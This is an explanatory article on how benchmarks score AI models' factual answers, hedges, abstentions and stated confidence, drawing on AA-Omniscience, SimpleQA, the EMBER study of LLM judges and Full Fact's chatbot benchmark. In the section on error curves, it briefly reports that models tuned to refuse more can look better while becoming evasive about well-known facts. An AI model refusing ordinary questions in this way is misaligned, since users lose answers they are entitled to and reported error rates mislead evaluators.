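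The test reports three numbers. If *N* is the number of questions,

accuracy = right / *N*

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / *N*

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

The hallucination rate's denominator excludes correct answers. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not what share of its answers are wrong.

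At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues mention a penalty of half a point as a possible remedy, but that would only help models that answer a lot, and a model that always abstained would still score 0.

A revised version with 3,000 questions replaced the original in October 2026. It drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company's results page for the test, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first at its highest setting, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

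Fable 5.2's net score of 67 implies that about 79 − 67 = 12% of its answers were wrong, leaving 9% that were partly right or abstentions. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 12 / 21 = 57%, or anywhere from 51% to 63% given the rounding. Only about 13% of the answers that were either right or wrong were wrong, though a reader could take "57%" to mean that most of its answers were false.

Gemini 4 Carbon's wrong answers amount to 4% of the questions it didn't get right, so they can't be much more than 4% of all questions. Its accuracy can't be above about 66%, because its net score is at most 64, the lowest score among the three Fable 5.2 settings that take the top three places. Carbon gives far fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2, but also fewer right ones. Fable 5.2 is reliable in that it usually has the answer, and Carbon in that it rarely gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right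 one.

Which is better depends on how bad an error is. The table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical cautious model with Carbon's hallucination rate and 40% accuracy. All scores are calculations and are given per 100 questions.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 40 |
| 1 | 67 | 38 |
| 3 | 43 | 33 |
| 9 | −29 | 18 |

The cautious model overtakes Fable 5.2 at a penalty of about 4, which corresponds to a threshold of roughly 80%. Fable 5.2 might abstain more often if the prompt stated a penalty of 9.

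A hallucination rate can also rise for reasons that have little to do with errors. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared two earlier versions on the original questions. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, which means wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, so the net scores are level. The hallucination rate still rose by 9 points, partly because it is a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, and there were fewer of those.

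This matters for Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. Suppose Fable 5.2 turned one abstention in every 100 questions into a right answer. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to its overall score. But its hallucination rate would rise by almost 3 points, from 12/21 to 12/20, subtracting 0.14. The overall score would therefore fall by about 0.04 points even though the model answered more questions correctly. The effect is tiny and arises only for models that are already very accurate, but it is a good reason to publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions alongside any combined score.

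### Truth without information

A model can get a hallucination rate of zero by never answering. An earlier benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, for example about the effects of frequent knuckle-cracking. It counts a reply as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "I have no comment" would also get a perfect truthfulness score.

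Lin and colleagues knew this, so they scored informativeness separately from truthfulness. Larger models in their tests were generally less truthful than smaller ones but more informative, so part of the small models' apparent honesty was a failure to say anything. The 8% hallucination rate of LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that ranks third on that measure in AA-Omniscience, may also partly reflect a failure to answer.

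### What happens to a hedge

The rules so far recognise answers and abstentions, but "I think it was KIRO-TV, but I'm not sure" is something in between. SimpleQA's grading instructions settle the matter by ignoring the hedge. They count a hedged wrong answer as wrong and a hedged right one as right. Applied to the question about *To Serve and Protect*, they would give these marks:

| Reply | Mark |
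|---|---|
| "KIRO-TV." | Wrong |
| "I think it was KIRO-TV, but I'm not sure." | Wrong |
| "I think it was KVOS-TV, but I'm not sure." | Right |
| "It was either KVOS-TV or KIRO-TV." | Wrong |
| "A station in Washington State." | Not attempted |
| "I don't know." | Not attempted |

AA-Omniscience's original grading instructions seem to differ from SimpleQA's on replies that admit ignorance and then list possible answers. In one of AA-Omniscience's examples, a model says that it isn't aware who proposed a certain thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply counts as not attempted because it begins with an admission of ignorance. SimpleQA's instructions would probably mark it wrong, since they treat a list of possible answers that includes false ones as an error. If wrong answers lose one point, the reply would then score 0 under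 AA-Omniscience's instructions and −1 under SimpleQA's.

When graders ignore hedges, a model that is 60% sure the answer is KIRO-TV has the same expected score with or without "probably", whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, the model's best reply is "I don't know". Such penalties therefore encourage the model to abstain when faithful uncertainty calls for "probably KIRO-TV". Kalai and colleagues call their three-way marking deliberately simple, and say that tests should also handle replies such as "I would guess".

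Waiving the penalty for hedged errors would be worse. If a hedged right answer still earned a full point and a hedged wrong answer lost no points, a model would score best by hedging every answer, even the ones it reliably gets right. To prevent this, a rule that waives the penalty must also give less than a full point for hedged right answers.

### Scoring a stated confidence

The Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, does exactly that. It needs a number instead of a "probably", so the evaluator has to ask for one. Wei and colleagues did this in a separate experiment, with a prompt that requested a best guess and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They found that models consistently overstated their confidence, but they reported the result as a calibration curve and not as a score. Here is what a Brier score would make of some possible replies:

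| Reply | Accuracy | Net score | Brier penalty (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KVOS-TV, 90% | 1 | +1 | 0.01 |
| KVOS-TV, 60% | 1 | +1 | 0.16 |
| KIRO-TV, 90% | 0 | −1 | 0.81 |
| KIRO-TV, 60% | 0 | −1 | 0.36 |
| KIRO-TV, 20% | 0 | −1 | 0.04 |

Accuracy and net score are the same for all three wrong replies. The Brier penalty differs sharply between them, but it rewards a model for judging its own answer well, whether or not the answer is correct. The wrong answer given at 20% confidence therefore gets a smaller penalty than the right answer given at 60%.

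Adding a point for a right answer, as Damani and colleagues did in training, removes this problem, and the result has a close connection to open rubrics. Suppose a model states a confidence *q*, and let *y* be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For any threshold *t* below *q*, the evaluator counts the answer and gives *y* points. For any threshold above *q*, the evaluator treats the reply as an abstention and gives *t* points. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score is

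*qy* + (1 − *q*²) / 2 = ½ [1 + *y* − (*q* − *y*)²]

Apart from the constants, this score is one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. The right answer at 60% now gets 0.92, and the wrong one at 20% gets 0.48. An evaluator who collects an answer and an honest confidence percentage can therefore estimate how a model would do at every threshold without a separate run for each.

The estimate depends on the assumption that a model would act on the confidence it states. The average also gives every threshold equal weight, whereas someone looking up a drug dose cares only about the high ones. A score at a threshold of, say, 95%, where a wrong answer loses 19 points, would suit that person better and can be calculated from the same data.

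Some evaluators already collect models' stated confidence but don't score it. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions in the Artificial Analysis ranking, models are asked to state their confidence in every answer. The ranking uses only the share of correct answers, so a model that always states 100% confidence scores the same as an equally accurate one that states 20% for its wrong answers.

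## Scoring wording and correctness separately

Under SimpleQA's grading instructions, hedging doesn't affect an answer's grade, so a model can't improve its score by expressing doubt. If hedged errors went unpenalized, a model could improve its score by hedging every answer. An evaluator can avoid both problems by grading each claim's correctness and wording separately, then reporting how often each combination occurs.

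Separate totals for two problems don't show how often both occur in the same answer. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union's summary, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, reports serious sourcing problems in a third of the answers, major accuracy problems in a fifth, and at least one significant problem in almost half. A third and a fifth add up to 53%, so at least about 3% of the answers must have had both problems, and as many as 20% could have. A reader can't tell whether the inaccurate answers usually had poor sourcing too or usually had acceptable sources. The BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanies the study also lists "over-confident tone" as a separate problem. A table of tone against accuracy would show how often confident answers were wrong.

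### The procedure

Each grading method in the following procedure comes from published work. The proposal is to combine these methods by keeping the graders separate, hiding the answer from one of them, and joining their results in one table. Suppose a model replies, "It was probably KIRO-TV, according to the British Columbia privacy commissioner's 1995 report."

1. **Sort the replies.** The evaluator separates answers from abstentions and from requests for clarification, which Sadi and colleagues recommend treating as an outcome that can earn credit.
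2. **Separate the claim from its hedge.** A splitter like the one in FActScore lists the claims. It then removes the hedge from each claim and stores the original wording separately.
3. **Judge the bare claim.** A grader compares the claim with a reference answer or other evidence, as in SimpleQA and FActScore.
4. **Rate the expressed confidence.** Another grader scores the original wording from 0 to 100, as Tao and colleagues' raters did, without knowing whether the claim is true. A placeholder hides the answer itself.
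5. **Check the citation.** A third grader applies Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test to the claim and the cited source.

| Grader | What the grader sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | "The series debuted on KIRO-TV" and the reference answer, KVOS-TV | False |
| Expressed confidence | "It was probably [station], according to [source]" | 65 out of 100 (an invented rating) |
| Support | "The series debuted on KIRO-TV" and the commissioner's report | Not supported |

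The evaluator combines the results only after all three graders have finished. If the graders are language models, each needs a separate conversation, because an earlier verdict in the same context could affect later ones.

### Two models with the same average

Two hypothetical models, D and E, answer the same 100 questions. The evaluator counts a rating of 80 or more as "sounds sure".

| Outcome | Model D | Model E |
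|---|---|---|
| Sounds sure and is right | 76 | 63 |
| Sounds sure and is wrong | 16 | 2 |
| Hedged and right | 4 | 7 |
| Hedged and wrong | 4 | 18 |
| No answer | 0 | 10 |

A blended score might average a model's marks for correctness and wording. The correctness mark is the percentage of all questions the model gets right, and the wording mark is the percentage of its answers that are either confident and right or hedged and wrong. Model D gets 80 for both, while model E gets 70 for correctness and 90 for wording, so both average 80.

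| Measure | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Blended score | 80 | 80 |
| Coverage (share of questions answered) | 100% | 90% |
| Selective risk (share of answers that are wrong) | 20% | 22% |
| Selective risk among answers that sound sure | 17% | 3% |
| Selective risk among hedged answers | 50% | 72% |

Someone who copies every answer and drops the hedges gets 20 errors from either model but 10 more right answers from D. Someone who relies only on answers that sound sure gets 16 errors from D and 2 from E. The blended score does not show this difference.

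The support check can further divide each row of the first table, which distinguishes between errors a model copied from a bad source and errors it introduced itself.

The joint table also provides the data for the curve that Yona and colleagues recommend, which plots right answers against errors. To draw it, the evaluator withholds hedged answers first and then, if there are still too many errors, confident ones at random.

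| Wrong answers allowed per 100 questions | Right answers kept by D | Right answers kept by E |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 10 | 63 |
| 8 | 38 | 65 |
| 16 | 76 | 68 |
| 20 | 80 | 70 |

E is better for anyone who can tolerate fewer than about 14 errors, and D is better for anyone who can tolerate more. D does so badly at the top of the table because its wording doesn't distinguish its 16 confident errors from its 76 confident right answers. Each curve would have more steps if it used the full ratings from 0 to 100 instead of two groups.

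The curve also helps judge claims of progress. A developer who makes a model refuse more questions will report fewer errors, but the model may only have moved along its old curve. Yona and colleagues therefore ask developers to show that a new method keeps more right answers at the same error rate. They also recommend testing for side effects, since a model tuned to refuse obscure questions can become evasive about well-known facts or less helpful with code.

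### Two tests for the graders

These tables are reliable only if the graders are. An evaluator can test the graders by changing one part of an answer at a time.

In a *hedge test*, the evaluator changes "It debuted on KVOS-TV" to "I'm not sure, but it debuted on KVOS-TV". The correctness verdict should stay the same, because the splitter should remove the hedge and give the correctness grader identical text both times. A changed verdict suggests a fault in the splitter or random variation in the grader. Running the unchanged answer twice shows how much variation to expect.

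In a *fact test*, the evaluator changes "I'm fairly sure it debuted on KVOS-TV" to "I'm fairly sure it debuted on KIRO-TV". The confidence rating should stay the same. A grader who knows the answer might rate the false sentence lower, and the evaluation would then overstate how cautious the model's wording is. Replacing the station's name with a placeholder should prevent this, but it can also remove useful context, so comparing ratings with and without the placeholder is worthwhile.

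Graders rating expressed confidence should be asked "How sure does the speaker sound?" rather than "How likely is this to be right?", because the second question encourages them to use their own knowledge. Steyvers and colleagues asked readers the second question, which suited a study of readers' trust.

### How graders respond to hedges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested how expressions of doubt and certainty affect the verdicts of five language models often used as graders at the time. Its benchmark, EMBER, contains 2,000 answers to trivia and search questions. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, once with a phrase expressing doubt and once with a phrase expressing certainty. The phrases were sampled by frequency from the 20 most common of each kind in model outputs, and human annotators checked that the rewritten answers sounded natural. Each judge saw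 the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and decided whether that version was correct.

Half of the answers came from GPT-4. According to the human labels, 844 of these 1,000 were right. With no hedges, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the right answers. With hedges, it accepted only 73.7%. It also became better at rejecting wrong answers (82.1% to 88.6%), which suggests that it had become stricter with hedged answers in general. The reported rates for right and wrong answers make it possible to calculate the accuracy that each judge would have assigned to GPT-4, whose accuracy by the human labels was 84%:

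| Judge | GPT-4's apparent accuracy without hedges | GPT-4's apparent accuracy with hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 42% |
| Llama-3-70B | 85% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 64% |

A developer who used GPT-4o as the judge would have concluded that teaching the model to express doubt had lowered its accuracy by 17 points, although every underlying answer was unchanged. GPT-4-turbo had a small bias the other way and accepted slightly more answers when they were hedged, including wrong ones.

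The choice of phrases may explain part of the drop. One hedge in the benchmark is "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which reads almost like a refusal. The judge could only mark replies correct or incorrect, and neither label clearly fits a reply that seems to both decline and answer. SimpleQA's graders have a third option for replies that don't attempt an answer, so they might behave differently. Phrases that expressed certainty had much less effect, lowering GPT-4o's acceptance of GPT-4's right answers by 1.5 points.

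EMBER also includes 823 pairs of answers to instructions, in which the judge has to pick the correct one. When only the correct answer was hedged, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is below chance. When both answers were hedged, Llama-3-8B's accuracy hardly changed (78.9%), but 22.1% of its verdicts switched, about equally in each direction. A hedge test should therefore count switched verdicts as well as the change in accuracy.

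A judge's dislike of hedges can also reverse a ranking. In another comparison, Llama-3-70B preferred the answers of the stronger of two GPT models 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after hedges were added to those answers. Some of this dislike may be reasonable, because a hedge can be a flaw in an answer to an easy question. One answer in the benchmark begins "I'm not sure" and then correctly gives 53 as the first prime number above 50. But an evaluator who wants to penalise needless doubt should do so in the score for wording, where the penalty is visible to everyone.

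Human graders did better. Nine people judged 100 of the answers, with three assigned to each version. They were right 87.3% of the time on answers without hedges and 87.0% on answers with them. They agreed somewhat less on the hedged versions (a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.79 for the unhedged ones). A sample of 100 answers can't rule out a bias of a few points, but a drop like GPT-4o's would have been obvious.

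The judges in this study are now old. Larger judges were generally less sensitive to hedges, so current ones may well do better. But newer judges are not always less sensitive, since GPT-4o was more sensitive than GPT-4-turbo on the trivia and search questions. Better prompts reduced the sensitivity but did not eliminate it. Evaluators can measure their own grader's sensitivity by running the hedge test on a few hundred answers.

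*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* has no fact test. In Tao and colleagues' data, correctness is less likely to have influenced people's ratings, because the sentences answered obscure SimpleQA questions and few raters would have known which were true. But those ratings don't show how people would respond to a false sentence about a well-known fact, so a fact test should include some easy questions.

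### Full Fact's separate criteria

After testing chatbots on false claims, Full Fact began a benchmark that scores factuality and transparency separately. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, covers the first ten weeks. Staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, and graded the replies by hand. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that the benchmark covered five models. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report that appears to describe the same test, names them as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

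Full Fact uses five criteria:

| Criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate claims, no hallucination, a fair account of the evidence |
| Transparency | Expressing uncertainty, citing good sources, admitting limitations, separating fact from opinion |
| Timeliness | Current information, and recognising when knowledge may be out of date |
| Consistency | The same answer over time and when the question is worded differently |
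| Civic responsibility | Balance on democratic questions, no amplifying of misinformation, support for informed participation |

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current or didn't reflect changes to a policy or figure. Several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They also attributed claims to sources inconsistently, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

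The error about the four nations shows why the claim and the hedge should be scored separately. A reply that gives England's rule for the whole UK makes too broad a claim. Adding "in England" would correct it, but adding "I think" would not, so the correctness grader should mark the reply wrong however cautious it sounds. An outdated figure presented as current is also a false claim, and the confident wording is a separate fault. Under Full Fact's criteria, a reply with such a figure could lose marks for factuality, transparency and timeliness.

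Transparency is the criterion closest to a score for wording, but it combines hedging with citation and other qualities. A chatbot that never hedges but cites excellent sources could get the same mark as one that hedges sensibly and cites nothing. Readers would need separate marks for expressed confidence and for support to tell the two apart.

Asking daily is a good way to measure consistency. Over ten weeks, each model gives up to 70 replies per question, comparable to the 100 repetitions that Wei and colleagues used to estimate internal confidence. The comparison is loose, because an answer that changes from one day to the next may reflect a new model version or new web pages as well as random choice. Repeating the same questions also doesn't show how a model would do on others, and one that gets 20 of the 22 right might do much worse on another 22.

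The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, generated more than 22,000 pairs of questions and answers from the UK government's website for its CitizenQuery-UK dataset. It used the dataset to compare 11 models on factuality, abstention rate and reply length. Reporting abstentions separately lets readers see whether a model avoids errors by declining to answer, but none of the three measures captures how sure an answer sounds.

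In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises a benchmark that outsiders can audit, and the first report includes the questions and Full Fact's reference answers. Other researchers could use these to collect new replies and grade wording, support and correctness separately.

### When graders agree on the wrong label

Agreement between graders, the usual evidence that labels are sound, can mislead, as the study of default hedging by Sadi and colleagues shows. Their rubric had three labels for factual replies: correct, incorrect and abstained. Replies that only declined to answer or asked for missing information were supposed to count as abstentions, but the two raters marked many of them incorrect and a few correct. One such reply read "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" and asked for more context.

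Both raters scored a shared set of 120 factual replies and gave the same label to 111 of them (92.5%, kappa = 0.853). In 19 of those 111, about one in six, both raters marked a request for clarification as an error, consistently applying a rule that differed from the rubric's.

Before the final analysis, Sadi and colleagues reviewed all 468 factual replies that contained wording typical of a refusal or a request for clarification. They changed 247 labels to "abstained", 238 of them on questions that didn't name the person or thing they were about. Replies that offered a possible answer kept their labels.

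With the original labels, the models would have appeared to answer nearly all of these incomplete questions, but the corrected labels show that they asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time. If all 238 replies had stayed in the data as errors, the error rate would have been about 68%, rather than the correct 52.0% of answers given. Sadi and colleagues have withdrawn the pre-audit figures used in the earlier version of the study and replaced them with the new ones.

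The corrected labels also show why an evaluator should report coverage and selective risk together:

| Measure | Complete questions | Incomplete questions |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 98.3% | 66.3% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Selective risk | 39.1% | 52.0% |

Removing essential information led the models to answer fewer questions, but they did worse on those they answered. As a result, they were slightly safer by the measure in the middle row, but their answers were much less reliable by the measure in the bottom row.

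The audit has its own weaknesses, since an AI assistant helped select the replies, the researchers reviewed their own data, and they looked for only one kind of mistake. But they published every changed label next to the original, so anyone can check the decisions. Comparing the distribution of labels with the rubric's categories before the analysis, as Sadi and colleagues suggest, would have caught the problem sooner. If hardly any replies to incomplete questions are labelled "abstained", someone should read a few of those replies.

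The same two raters coded both correctness and hedging, so they could have known whether an answer was wrong when they judged how sure it sounded. This may have strengthened or weakened the measured link between hedges and errors. Having different raters code correctness and hedging would remove this uncertainty.

Answers that state an assumption or note that something is missing also need their own label. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) did either. "Assuming you mean Geronimo, he was an Apache" discloses its assumption and still gives an answer, so it is neither a hidden guess nor an abstention. A correctness grader should judge it as a claim about Geronimo, and the evaluator should record the disclosure separately, as Sadi and colleagues recommend.

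### Objections

A splitter sometimes can't separate a hedge from a claim. The consumer group Which? found that Copilot produced the claim that people were always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight. The word "always" sounds confident, but it also makes the claim false. Replacing it with "usually" would change the claim itself rather than just make it more cautious. A workable rule is to treat words about how often, how much or where as part of the claim, and to remove words about how sure the speaker is.

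"May" can be part of a claim or express the speaker's doubt about it. "The drug may cause drowsiness" usually describes a side effect that some patients have, so removing "may" would turn a true claim into a false one. In "it may have debuted on KIRO-TV", the word expresses doubt, and leaving it in the claim can raise the score undeservedly. For difficult cases, two people can independently separate the doubt from the claim, and the evaluator can put the sentences they disagree about in a separate row of the table. If that row contains many sentences, as it might for essays on history or politics, separate scores for wording and correctness will not mean much.

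Others may object that separate scores make models hard to rank. Buyers have to choose one model, and if an evaluation publishes six scores, each developer can advertise the one on which its own model wins. A single score, fixed in advance, prevents that. For example, *epistemic-bench*, a small open benchmark that so far shows demonstration figures, gives each model the plain average of seven measures, but warns that an average can hide a weakness.

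The joint table allows a ranking without a general-purpose average, provided that the evaluator states who will use the answers and what an error costs. With a penalty of *L* points for a wrong answer, the scores for people who rely only on answers that sound sure are

Model D: 76 − 16*L*

Model E: 63 − 2*L*

so E is better once an error costs more than about 0.93 points. For people who ignore hedges, the scores are 80 − 20*L* and 70 − 20*L*, and D is better at any cost. If a model keeps more right answers than its rival at every error rate, no such choice is necessary. But D and E have curves that cross, and any single ranking of them favours one kind of user.

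Graders score wording and correctness separately so that one judgement doesn't distort the other. The most serious objection is that harm depends on both together, since a wrong drug dose stated flatly is more dangerous than the same dose with a warning to check it. The joint table accounts for this by counting confident errors, of which D made 16 and E made 2.

How much less harm a hedged error does depends on how readers respond to it, and this can change the comparison. At the error rates that Kim and colleagues measured among people shown first-person hedges, the 20 errors by each model would lead to about 11 wrong final answers for D and 10 for E. E's large advantage in wording would therefore prevent only about one wrong final answer per 100 questions. Those error rates come from yes-or-no medical questions with hedges placed at random, and readers might respond more strongly to hedges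 they had learned to trust.
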